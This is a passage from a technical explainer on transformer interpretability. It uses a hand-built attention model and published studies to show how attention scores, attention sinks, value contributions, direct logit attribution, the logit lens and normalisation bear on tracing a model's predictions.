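The rotation also removes part of the freedom described above. Kim notes that rescaling still works, since stretching a vector before rotating it gives the same result as stretching it afterward, but most other changes of basis now alter the scores. Morrow estimates that the number of unused degrees of freedom falls from D² to D. The result about key biases no longer holds, because the head rotates the bias by a different angle at each position, so the bias's contribution to the scores varies along the row.

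### Splitting a score into parts

The trace says that the "+" has a score of 10 with the "6", but not which properties of the two tokens produced it. In the hand-built model one can find out by multiplying the score out. Each embedding is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so each dot product is a sum of four terms:

| Part of the query × part of the key | "4" | "6" | "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
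| "+" token × digit token | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| "+" token × digit's position | 0 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Position of the "+" × digit token | −4.8 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Position of the "+" × digit's position | 0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Scaled score | 8 | 10 | 4 |

In a large model, the vector at a position contains far more than a token and a position, and nobody knows the full list of ingredients in advance. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, get an approximate list from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few "features". Each feature is a direction in the stream, and researchers label it by looking at the texts in which it is active. At position i, the stream is then

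r_i = Σ_m c_im f_m + b + ε_i

where f_m is the direction of feature m, c_im is how active it is, b is a constant vector, and ε_i is the part the autoencoder fails to capture. Putting this into the dot product gives

s_ij = (1/√d_k) Σ_m Σ_n c_im c_jn (W_Q f_m · W_K f_n) + terms containing b or ε

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. Together with the constant and error terms, these terms add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues use the name QK attribution for the method of computing all the terms and listing the largest. If the model normalises the stream first, one has to replace the normalisation with a linear approximation before using the formula. Liu and Deng write out a similar sum but leave out normalisation and the error.

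Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method to fill a gap in the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues had drawn of computations on individual prompts. Those graphs treated the attention weights as fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", they could show that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sally" because heads at the second "Aunt" had copied it from earlier in the text, but not why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

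Kamath and colleagues found two kinds of match in these heads' scores, one favouring any name and the other favouring the names of aunts and uncles. The "Sally" token carried the information that it was an aunt's or uncle's name because earlier heads had matched a first name with the title before it. To test this account, they picked the roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads that did most to connect the two tokens, and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed these features only when calculating the scores, so the heads could still copy the information if they attended there. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

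In a similar multiple-choice case, the prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers B. The heads that fetch the letter had high scores for positions with "correct answer" features. Part of each score came from the constant term on the query side, which suggests that these heads always attend more to correct answers. Another part came from features specific to giving a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, and in further tests also added them to A or C. The model's answer changed as they varied the strength, which they take as validation of the mechanism. How the model determined that 1945 was correct remained partly unclear, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

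These steering tests are much better evidence than the lists of terms alone, which show only what contributed to a score in one run.

A score can also have several independent causes. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", one match was between "Mary" and "token after Mary", and another was between features for aunts' and uncles' names on both sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. Kamath and colleagues say that even this is a dramatic oversimplification.

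Other methods start from features that the researcher chooses. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B prompts like "the jam is in box Z" and asked where the jam was. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had shown that models can look up such answers by position in the list or by name. Lee and colleagues split each query into a part for order, a part for the name, and a remainder, which also splits each score into three. In one example, the order part and the name part each gave a positive score to a different wrong box. Such errors can disappear after the softmax if the right box still has the highest score. Part of the scores also remained unexplained, and any decomposition of this kind should report how much. When the researchers swapped the order and name parts of two boxes' keys, most of the attention moved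 to the other box, whereas swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect.

### Explaining one score does not explain the choice

Attention depends on competition between positions, so explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues' method computes the terms for every position, including negative ones that hold a score down. But they acknowledge that they had no automatic way to find the negative terms that matter, and had to look for them by hand.

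The table for the hand-built model shows how the problem arises. The largest term in the "6" column is 12.8, for the match between a "+" and an even digit. This term doesn't explain why the "6" scores higher than the "4", because the "4" has the same 12.8 and the same −4.8. The "6" leads the "4" by 2 entirely because of position (3.2 − 1.2). Position favours the "1" over the "6" by 2, but the "6" still scores higher because the terms for its token add up to 8. The reason the "6" scores highest therefore depends on which token it is compared with. In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues set position aside, although they note that with several aunts in the text it could be what makes the head pick the most recent.

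The same score can also lead to very different weights. In "4 6 1 +", the "1" at position 2 has a score of 4 and gets 0.002 of the weight. In "1 1 1 +", the "1" at position 2 has the same key, query and score, but the other scores are now 2, 0 and −10, so it gets 0.867. Even a complete explanation of the score of 4 therefore can't explain why the weights differ. The second case also doesn't show that the head looks for odd digits, because the softmax weights must sum to 1 whatever the scores are.

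Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility for large models in *HeadVis*, a follow-up that introduces a tool for studying heads across many texts. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A's keys higher scores than B's. They had previously examined one query and one key at a time, and write that they could not have seen any logic based on competition that way.

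Luger and colleagues also found cases where attributions on individual examples fitted a rule that was too broad. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its scores came from a match between a "1" and a three-digit ending, which suggested it handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried the years one after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

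In deep models, even the row and column labels can mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw another head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a", with a weight of 0.87. They could explain the score only after splitting it up. An earlier head had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at the "a", and this head responds when one country doesn't fit with another. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A column's label always gives the key's position, but it identifies what the key contains only in a one-layer model, where the key depends on just its token and position.

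## The attention-weighted sum of values

The next step of the trace combines the attention weights with the values. In the hand-built model, W_V doubles the first coordinate of an embedding and discards the second. The value of "4" is therefore (−2, 0), the value of "6" is (2, 0), and "1" and "+" both have (0, 0). For the "+" in "4 6 1 +", the sum is:

| Source | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
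|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.119 | (−2, 0) | (−0.24, 0) |
| "6" | 0.879 | (2, 0) | (1.76, 0) |
| "1" | 0.002 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "+" | 0.000 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Head output | | | (1.52, 0) |

The product in the last column is the source's contribution. It is a more useful unit than the weight because the contributions add up to exactly what the head writes to the residual stream, and because they have a direction, which weights lack. Here the "4" contributes in the opposite direction to the "6" and cancels 0.24 of the 1.76.

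The third prediction about the published sequence, that the head output at the final "+" lies closest to the value of the 6, holds too. Mahajne and Moldwin describe the head outputs at both "+" signs as "basically copies" of the last even number's value. This result is not independent of the attention weights, though. If m is the position of the last even number, the gap between the head output and its value is

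a_i − v_m = Σ_j α_ij (v_j − v_m)

With a weight of 0.9 on position m, the head output's distance from v_m is at most a tenth of the distance from v_m to the furthest value in the sequence. With a weight only just above half, the output could be closer to another value that lies between v_m and a more distant one. The third prediction therefore adds little when the weight is close to 1 and more when the weight is lower.

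### The output matrix

Neither two-dimensional model needs W_O, because each has a single head whose values have as many coordinates as the embeddings. In the original transformer, a value had only 64 coordinates and the stream had 512, so comparing the two makes sense only after the head's block of W_O has mapped the value into the stream. The contribution of position j to position i through head h is then

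u_ij^(h) = α_ij^(h) W_O^(h) v_j^(h)

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) starts from this formula. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads, so at the hundredth token it adds 3,200 contributions, one for each head and position. These can reinforce or cancel one another, both across heads and across positions.

Another reason to apply W_O first is that the lengths of values, like the distances between queries and keys, are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O^(h) with W_O^(h) M⁻¹ leaves every contribution unchanged, but it can change the lengths of values and the angles between them. In a model without W_O, nothing would undo M, so the values can't be changed this way without changing the contributions. Mahajne and Moldwin's plot of values therefore shows the vectors as the head will add them, and the vectors' positions can be meaningfully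 compared with the output regions.

Some models also add a bias vector to every value. Because a query's attention weights sum to 1, the bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends. Listing the bias separately is clearer than dividing it among the source positions, which would make each source appear to have supplied part of it.

### A right answer with the wrong attention

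The input "4 1 1 1 1 1 1 +" has only one even digit, so the answer should be 4. With the position vectors continued by the same rule, the "+" at position 7 gives these results:

| Source | Position | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0 | 0.137 | (−0.275, 0) |
| "1" | 1 | 0.041 | (0, 0) |
| "1" | 2 | 0.062 | (0, 0) |
| "1" | 3 | 0.092 | (0, 0) |
| "1" | 4 | 0.137 | (0, 0) |
| "1" | 5 | 0.205 | (0, 0) |
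| "1" | 6 | 0.306 | (0, 0) |
| "+" | 7 | 0.019 | (0, 0) |

The last "1" gets more than twice the weight of the "4" because its position vector raises the second coordinate of its key to 3, while that coordinate is only 2 for the "4" at position 0. The query of the "+" is one fifth as long as the query at position 3, which brings the scores closer together and spreads the weights more evenly.

If the hypothesis is that the head finds the most recent even digit by scoring it above everything else, it is wrong about this input. The "4" has neither the highest score nor more than half of the weight. The prediction about the head output is also wrong, since (−0.275, 0) is much closer to the value of a "1" than to the value of the "4". But the model still outputs 4, with probability 0.53, because none of the other sources adds anything and a small contribution from the "4" is enough.

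The failure is not visible in the output alone, and someone reading only the weights might wrongly conclude that the head copies the token before the "+". The clearest example of what the weights leave out is the "1" at position 4, which has exactly the same weight as the "4" but contributes nothing. This input fits a revised hypothesis that the head averages over many positions and that odd digits drop out because their values are zero.

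### Norm-based analysis

Contributions in a large model have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so researchers often reduce each one to a single number. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using its length, or norm:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the vector that the head reads at position j and b_V is the value bias. The matrices are on the right because Kobayashi and colleagues write vectors as rows. In the example above, the measure is 0.275 for the "4" and zero for everything else, so it correctly identifies the source, which the weights misidentify.

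They applied it to BERT, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that many BERT heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph, and suggested that this was a way of doing nothing, but the weights alone couldn't confirm it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's contributions were small because its transformed vector f(x) tended to be short where its weight was high (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words there was almost no such relationship.

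BERT also seemed to reduce the influence of common words through shorter transformed vectors rather than lower attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so a display of the weights alone would not show this effect.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that gets a disproportionate share of attention but carries little information. In current language models the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text.

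*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that attention weights sum to 1 whether or not any visible position is useful. A common explanation for attention sinks is that, when no position is useful, putting the weight on a token with a very short value vector keeps the head's output small.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. On the text they plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest. The head therefore writes a large vector to the stream when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the marker, even though the attention weights look equally decisive in both cases.

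Sinks are very common in some models. Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In *ValueDiff*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) measured the average weight on the first token, which was 0.59 in Llama 3.1-8B and 0.41 in Qwen3-4B, but about 0.03 in two Qwen3.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B.

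The models with low numbers have other ways to reduce a head's output, and a trace has to include them. Qwen3.5 multiplies the result of attention by a gate, so the trace has to scale each contribution by the same factor. GPT-OSS-20B adds to each softmax a learned entry that belongs to no token, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1.

Sinks receive large attention weights, but their values are short. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the first token's value with a typical value in the same head, in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The median ratio of the first token's value length to the typical length was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model. They measured values before W_O, so the exact ratios depend on the arbitrary choice described above. The first token's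 keys are also short, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), but they score highly because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports weights and value lengths together for a robot-control model that reads images and written instructions. The contrast in weights was greatest in layer 1:

| Source | Total weight | Length of value |
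|---|---|---|
| Beginning marker | 0.780 | 0.73 |
| Instruction tokens | 0.112 | 6.19 (median) |
| Image tokens | 0.012 | 12.50 (median) |

The marker has seven times as much weight as all the instruction tokens together. Multiplying weight by value length gives about 0.57 for the marker and, if the instruction tokens' values all point the same way, about 0.69 for the instruction. By this rough calculation from averages and medians, the instruction would then contribute more than the marker despite its smaller weight.

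Sinks still contribute something to the sum. A weight of 0.9 on a value a fifth of the usual length gives 0.18, far more than any other token contributes if a hundred of them share the remaining 0.1. For each head, Mudarisov and colleagues checked whether the first token, the current token, or some other token most often had the largest product of weight and value length. It was the first token in about 51% of heads in Gemma-7B and 60% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the other three models, the most common result was a token other than the first or the current one.

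The direction of the sink's value also seems to matter. Mudarisov and colleagues found that it points slightly against the values of other tokens, with typical cosines of −0.1 to −0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone got about −0.2 in Llama 3.1-8B after applying W_O, so the pattern isn't just an effect of measuring before that step. They argue that the sink cancels some of the drift that builds up from many small weights on other tokens. Two of their results fit this: the head output was shortest when the sink had somewhat less than all of the weight, and the model's predictions got worse when they set the sink's values to zero.

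### What lengths leave out

Norm-based analysis can't detect cancellation, because it discards direction. The hand-built model gives a clear example on the input "1 1 1 1 6 6 4 +", where the correct answer is 4:

| Source | Position | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 4 | 0.197 | (0.39, 0) |
| "6" | 5 | 0.294 | (0.59, 0) |
| "4" | 6 | 0.439 | (−0.88, 0) |
| All others | | 0.070 | (0, 0) |
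| Head output | | | (0.105, 0) |

The "4" has the highest score and the largest weight, and it contributes the longest vector. But the two "6"s contribute in the opposite direction and together outweigh it, so the model answers 6, with probability 0.41. The attention score is as predicted but the output is wrong, the reverse of the earlier failure. Testing the stricter prediction, that the correct digit gets more than half of the weight, would have revealed the problem.

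Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a measure that takes direction into account. Their contribution weight is the share of the output that a source supplies along the output's own direction. For a single head it is

c_ij = (a_i · u_ij) / ‖a_i‖² = α_ij × (‖W_O v_j‖ / ‖a_i‖) × cos(a_i, W_O v_j)

where a_i is the head output after W_O. These shares sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative or greater than 1. In "4 6 1 +", the "6" gets 1.16 and the "4" gets −0.16. In the failed example, the "4" gets −8.4 and the two "6"s get 3.8 and 5.6. Numbers that large are a useful warning that the output is a small difference between large contributions.

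In Llama 3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well simpler quantities predict this measure for tokens after the first. The attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation. Multiplying it by the relative length of the value raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. For these tokens, then, leaving out direction loses more than leaving out length. (When they removed tokens from the computation, their measure also predicted the damage better than weights or lengths did.)

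Even this measure compares a contribution only with the output of attention and ignores how later parts of the model use that output. Suppose every "1" in "4 1 1 1 1 1 1 +" had the value (0, −5) instead of zero. Together they would contribute a vector of length 4.2, and the contribution weight of the "4" would fall below half a percent. But the second coordinate changes the logits of "4" and "6" by equal amounts, so the choice between them would still depend entirely on the 0.275 from the "4". In a large model, a long contribution can likewise point in a direction that no later part of the model uses.

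A contribution of zero doesn't mean that a token has no effect, either, because the token still takes weight away from the others. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes this explicit for sinks. If the first token's value is close to zero, then

a_i ≈ (1 − α_i0) × (the average of the other values, in proportion to their weights)

so the sink's weight works like a volume control for everything else. The "1"s do the same in the hand-built model. If the mask also hid all six of them from the "+", the weight of the "4" would rise from 0.137 to 0.88, and the head output would change from (−0.275, 0) to (−1.76, 0).

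Park and colleagues give a formula for hiding one source and rescaling the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. They use it to study which tokens a model can drop from memory. The head output changes by

(α_ij / (1 − α_ij)) × ‖v_j − a_i‖

The change depends on the value's distance from the head output, not from zero. The "1" at position 6 contributes zero, but the formula still gives a change of 0.12, nearly half the length of the original head output.

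## Adding to the residual stream and reading the output

The head output at the final "+" of "4 6 1 +" is (1.52, 0). The model adds it to the embedding already at that position:

(0, −2.5) + (1.52, 0) = (1.52, −2.5)

The output head then takes the dot product of this sum with each row of W. The row for "6" is (2, −1), which gives a logit of 2 × 1.52 + 2.5 = 5.54. Reading the embedding by itself in the same way shows what the addition changed:

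| Token | Logit, embedding alone | Probability | Logit, after the addition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 2.5 | 0.4787 | −0.54 | 0.0023 |
| "6" | 2.5 | 0.4787 | 5.54 | 0.9935 |
| "1" | 0 | 0.0393 | 0 | 0.0039 |
| "+" | −2.5 | 0.0032 | −2.5 | 0.0003 |

Without the head output, 4 and 6 each have a probability of 0.479. Together that is 96%, so the embedding of the "+" is enough to establish that an even digit comes next, but not which one. The head output determines which even digit it is by raising the logit of 6 by 3.04 and lowering the logit of 4 by the same amount. It leaves the other two logits unchanged.

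The position of a "+" affects how much its embedding raises the probability of an even digit. At position 7 the embedding is (0, −0.5), and without attention the two even digits would have a combined probability of only 67%. At position 8 the embedding would be (0, 0), and without attention all four tokens would be equally likely. A trace of a "+" at position 3 doesn't show this.

### The same addition in the trained model

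Mahajne and Moldwin found the same division of labour. Both "+" sums in their trace fall in the correct output regions, so the prediction about the logits holds. The prediction about the other tokens also holds, because the head outputs move the digits toward the region for "+".

In the hand-built model, the embedding of the "+" lies exactly on the boundary between the regions for 4 and 6, so without attention the model would give both numbers equal probability. The trained model, by contrast, gives almost all the probability to one even number within that number's region. Without the head output, it would therefore predict one even number with high confidence, usually the wrong one, unless a "+" embedding happened to lie near a boundary. High confidence at this stage would not mean that the model had already found the answer.

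This also affects the prediction about output regions, which requires the embedding to start outside the region for 6. A "+" at position 7 has the same embedding in every sequence, so it can start inside the region of at most one even number. If the answer is that number, the result doesn't show that the addition moved the vector across a boundary. Tracing the second sequence, with a 2 in place of the 9, would solve this problem. If the model answers 6 in one case and 2 in the other, at least one of the two additions must have moved the vector across a boundary.

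### Direct logit attribution

Since the hand-built output head is linear, each vector added to the stream makes its own contribution to each logit. For a vector u and a token t, the contribution is

W_t · u

where W_t is the row of W for that token. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. It works at any level of detail: a whole layer, one head, one source position within a head, or one neuron of a feed-forward network. For the final "+" it gives:

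| Vector added to the stream | Logit of 4 | Logit of 6 | 6 minus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector of "+" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Position vector | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Head, from the "4" | 0.48 | −0.48 | −0.95 |
| Head, from the "6" | −3.52 | 3.52 | 7.03 |
| Head, from the "1" and the "+" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.54 | 5.54 | 6.08 |

The token vector of "+" adds 4 to the logit of 6, the largest contribution in the column for 6. But it adds just as much to the logit of 4, so it can't explain why the model chose 6 over 4. The last column removes everything the two logits have in common, which leaves +7.03 from the "6", −0.95 from the "4", and nothing from the embedding.

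A difference of logits also has a fixed meaning. The softmax turns a difference of 6.08 into odds of e^6.08, so "6" is about 437 times as probable as "4". A single logit has no absolute scale, as Ferrando and colleagues note, because adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax's output. For example, adding (0, 1) to every row of W in the hand-built model would change the row for "6" to (2, 0) and reduce the embedding's contribution to its logit from 2.5 to 0, but all the logit differences and probabilities would stay the same.

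Which difference to use depends on the question. Comparing 6 with 4 addresses why the model chose this particular even digit, and the whole difference comes from the head. Comparing 6 with 1 partly addresses why it chose an even digit at all, and the embedding supplies 2.5 of the difference and the head 3.04. If there is no obvious rival, one can compare a token with the average of the whole vocabulary. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) does this by subtracting the average row from the token's row, which also removes the arbitrary constant.

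### Two heads that make sense only together

A badly chosen difference can make a useful component seem to contribute nothing. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a simplified version of a standard test. In the full version, a sentence mentions John and Mary, then says that John gave something to someone, and the model has to complete it with "Mary". Adhikari's version has a start marker, two names from a set of six, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model has to give the name that appeared only once. The models had no feed-forward network and no normalisation, so their logits can be split exactly into parts.

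A model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads was always right. Adhikari split its residual stream at the last position into the contributions of its components, and compared each with the directions of the correct name, the wrong name, their sum and their difference. One head's output was closest to the sum and the other's was closest to the difference. In an idealised form, with made-up units, the arithmetic is:

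| | Correct name | Wrong name | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sum" head | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| "Difference" head | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The "sum" head supplies half of the correct name's lead over the four names that aren't in the prompt, but contributes 0 to its lead over the wrong name that is. Someone who measured only the second lead might conclude that the head does nothing. In the hand-built model, the embedding similarly raises 4 and 6 equally, and the head separates them.

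The real heads' outputs are less distinct than those in the table. Adhikari says that the analysis is "not foolproof", because the "difference" head's output also points partly toward the correct name and toward the sum. With the idealised numbers, the "difference" head alone would still rank the correct name first, so the sums don't show whether the model needs the other head to get the answer right. The one-head model's failure doesn't show this either, since that model was trained separately.

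The "difference" head puts about half of its attention on the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Adhikari interprets the head's value and output matrices as partly subtracting from a name's logit. Only the signed contributions to the logits show this subtraction. From the attention weights alone, the head would seem to copy the wrong name.

### Long lists and cancellation

In a large model, the list of contributions is very long and much of it cancels. Oskin split the logits of 18 models into contributions from single feed-forward neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total in its favour. Because of this cancellation, one prediction seemed to depend on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the sum of absolute contributions, but on only dozens when measured against the net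 total. In the model Oskin studied most closely, 53 components accounted for 90% of a prediction.

The shorter list is easier to read, but it is short partly because a few positive contributions are enough to reach 90% of the net when the opposing contributions are large. The hand-built model has the same problem on "1 1 1 1 6 6 4 +", where it wrongly answers 6. The two "6"s contribute +1.58 and +2.35 to the difference between 6 and 4, and the "4" contributes −3.51, for a net of 0.42. Either "6" alone contributes several times the net, but an explanation that included only that "6" would leave out the "4", which got more attention than any other token.

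Oskin has stronger evidence than the count because he also tested the short lists by removing components. Keeping eight listed components at the position making the prediction, and setting all the others to zero, was enough for the model to produce the same token. Keeping eight random components was never enough in 115 predictions. He argues that most of the opposing contributions keep the residual stream organised rather than support a different answer. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of its input, regardless of which token the model is about to predict.

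### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution reads one addition at a time. The logit lens uses the same output head to read the whole stream partway through the model, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

logits at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(r_ℓ)

Here r_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The first table in this section is a logit lens with two readings, one before attention and one after. If a model has no normalisation, the change from one reading to the next is the attribution of the layer in between. For example, the logit difference between 6 and 4 goes from 0 to 6.08, all from the head.

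The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, applying it to GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the readings moved fairly steadily toward the model's final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a typical example in which a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct next token, C, may enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer.

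Training fits the output head only to the final stream, so earlier layers don't have to encode information the same way. Because the stream has no privileged axes, a layer can write its result in any direction as long as some later layer reads it from there. How the output head would decode that direction before the final layer has no effect on the model's prediction. A change across such a series therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its prediction changed.

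Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave few sensible readings for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. For BLOOM and the OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. On average, the readings also favoured some tokens more than the model's final output did. This bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits, although one model had 160 million parameters and the other 12 billion.

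*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that rare tokens dominate the early readings. This is probably because there are tens of thousands of rare tokens, so a reading with little meaning will usually have one of them at the top.

Oskin shows that the wrong code can also hide a real connection. He estimated how strongly components in the middle of a model drive the components that read from them. When he described the writing component through the output head and the reading component in its own layer's terms, the correlation between the estimates and the actual connections was −0.02. When he described both in the reading component's terms, the correlation was +0.28.

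Even a correct reading doesn't show what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. The second case occurs in the hand-built model. The embedding of the "6" at position 1 is (1, 2.5), to which the output head assigns probability 0.88 for "+" and 0.04 for "6". But the attention head doubles the 1 in the first coordinate and carries it to the final "+", and without it the model couldn't choose 6.

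One solution is to translate each layer's code before reading it. Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer, to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens applied to A_ℓ r_ℓ + b_ℓ

The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted the next token better at every depth. Because it is trained, though, it might supply part of the answer itself. To test this, Belrose and colleagues removed from the model's own residual stream the directions that most influenced the tuned lens, and found that these tended to have an unusually strong influence on the model too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether the frequent words that the tuned lens finds in early layers were a product of its training, and concluded that they reflect what the layers contain.

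Mahajne and Moldwin compare one of their plots to the logit lens. They draw the 96 values over the map of output regions, although that map applies to the sum z and each value is only one part of z. In the hand-built model, reading the value of "6" this way gives 6 with probability 0.96. In the trained model the comparison is looser, because the region that contains a value doesn't determine which region will contain the sum.

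### Normalisation

The attributions so far have been exact because the sum went straight into the output head. Most language models normalise the final vector before it reaches the output head. If the hand-built model used RMS normalisation, it would divide the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates. For (1.52, −2.5) the divisor is 2.07, so the logit for 6 would become 5.54 / 2.07 = 2.68.

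The usual approach, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows, is to hold the divisor at its value in the run. Dividing each part by 2.07 gives 1.47 for the head output and 1.21 for the embedding, which add up to 2.68. But removing the head output would also shorten the vector. The divisor would fall to 1.77, and the embedding alone would give a logit of 1.41. The logit for 6 would therefore fall by 1.26, which is 0.21 less than the head's attribution of 1.47, because the smaller divisor increases the embedding's contribution.

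Taking the difference between 6 and 4 solves the problem here, but not in general. The head's attribution is 2.94, and removing the head's output lowers the difference by the same amount, because the embedding contributes nothing to the difference with or without the head. The contribution of the "4" has an attribution of −0.46, but removing it would increase the difference by only 0.31.

In a more extreme case, another layer might write a second copy of (1.52, −2.5) to the stream. Attribution with a fixed divisor would assign that layer half of every logit, but removing the layer would leave the logits unchanged, because normalisation cancels the doubling.

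A component can also change the output probabilities even when its attribution to every logit is 0. Suppose the stream had a third coordinate, equal to 0 in this run, and every row of W had a 0 in that position. The model would answer 6 with probability 0.93. If a component then wrote 5 into that coordinate, its attribution to every logit would be 0, but the larger divisor would shrink all the logits and lower the probability of 6 to 0.69.

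Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters in a real model. They compared two quantities for a component that writes the vector u to a final stream r:

attribution = W · N_fixed(u)

direct effect = W · N(r) − W · N(r − u)

N is the final normalisation, and N_fixed is N with its scale held at the value from the run. The direct effect excludes anything intermediate layers do with u. Both quantities were calculated for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between them was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

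They then removed the normalisation. Removing it all at once breaks the model, so they replaced one normalisation step at a time with division by a fixed number and continued training between replacements. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, the gap was zero, as it must be when everything after the sum is linear. A control model with the same amount of extra training but its normalisation intact had a gap of 58%, so the extra training did not close the gap.

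An error of half the typical effect is large enough to change which heads seem important. But that error was an average over all heads, and Baroni and colleagues used single logits. The error for the difference between two tokens' logits could be smaller or larger. Their models without normalisation are also slightly worse at predicting text and clearly overconfident. The internals of these models resemble those of the originals but don't match them exactly, so an exact attribution in one of them is only approximate evidence about GPT-2.

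They also found a counterpart to the unread third coordinate in GPT-2 Medium. Its last feed-forward layer has a few "confidence neurons", which affect all the logits about equally and so hardly affect the differences between them. Replacing the activity of any of the three strongest with its average made the original model's predictions worse, but had no effect after the normalisation was removed. These neurons seem to work by changing the divisor, an effect that an attribution with a fixed divisor can't detect.

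Normalisation inside the model causes similar problems. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when others are missing. When the researchers removed the main heads and kept all the normalisation scales at their original values, the backup heads still showed 81% of their usual growth. Rescaling therefore accounted for about a fifth of the apparent response to the removal.

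### What later layers do with an addition

Even without normalisation, direct logit attribution covers only the direct path from a component to the output head. In a deeper model, later layers also read what the component wrote and can cancel, amplify or transform it.

To illustrate cancellation, suppose the hand-built model had a second layer that read the head's output and wrote back −0.9 times the same vector. The head's attribution to the difference between 6 and 4 would still be +6.08, and the second layer's would be −5.47. Both numbers are correct, and they add up to 0.61. But removing the head would also remove the second layer's contribution, so the head's real effect on the difference would be only 0.61.

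Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in a trained model with four layers. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output was still present in the stream at each depth, using the ratio

(r · u) / ‖u‖²

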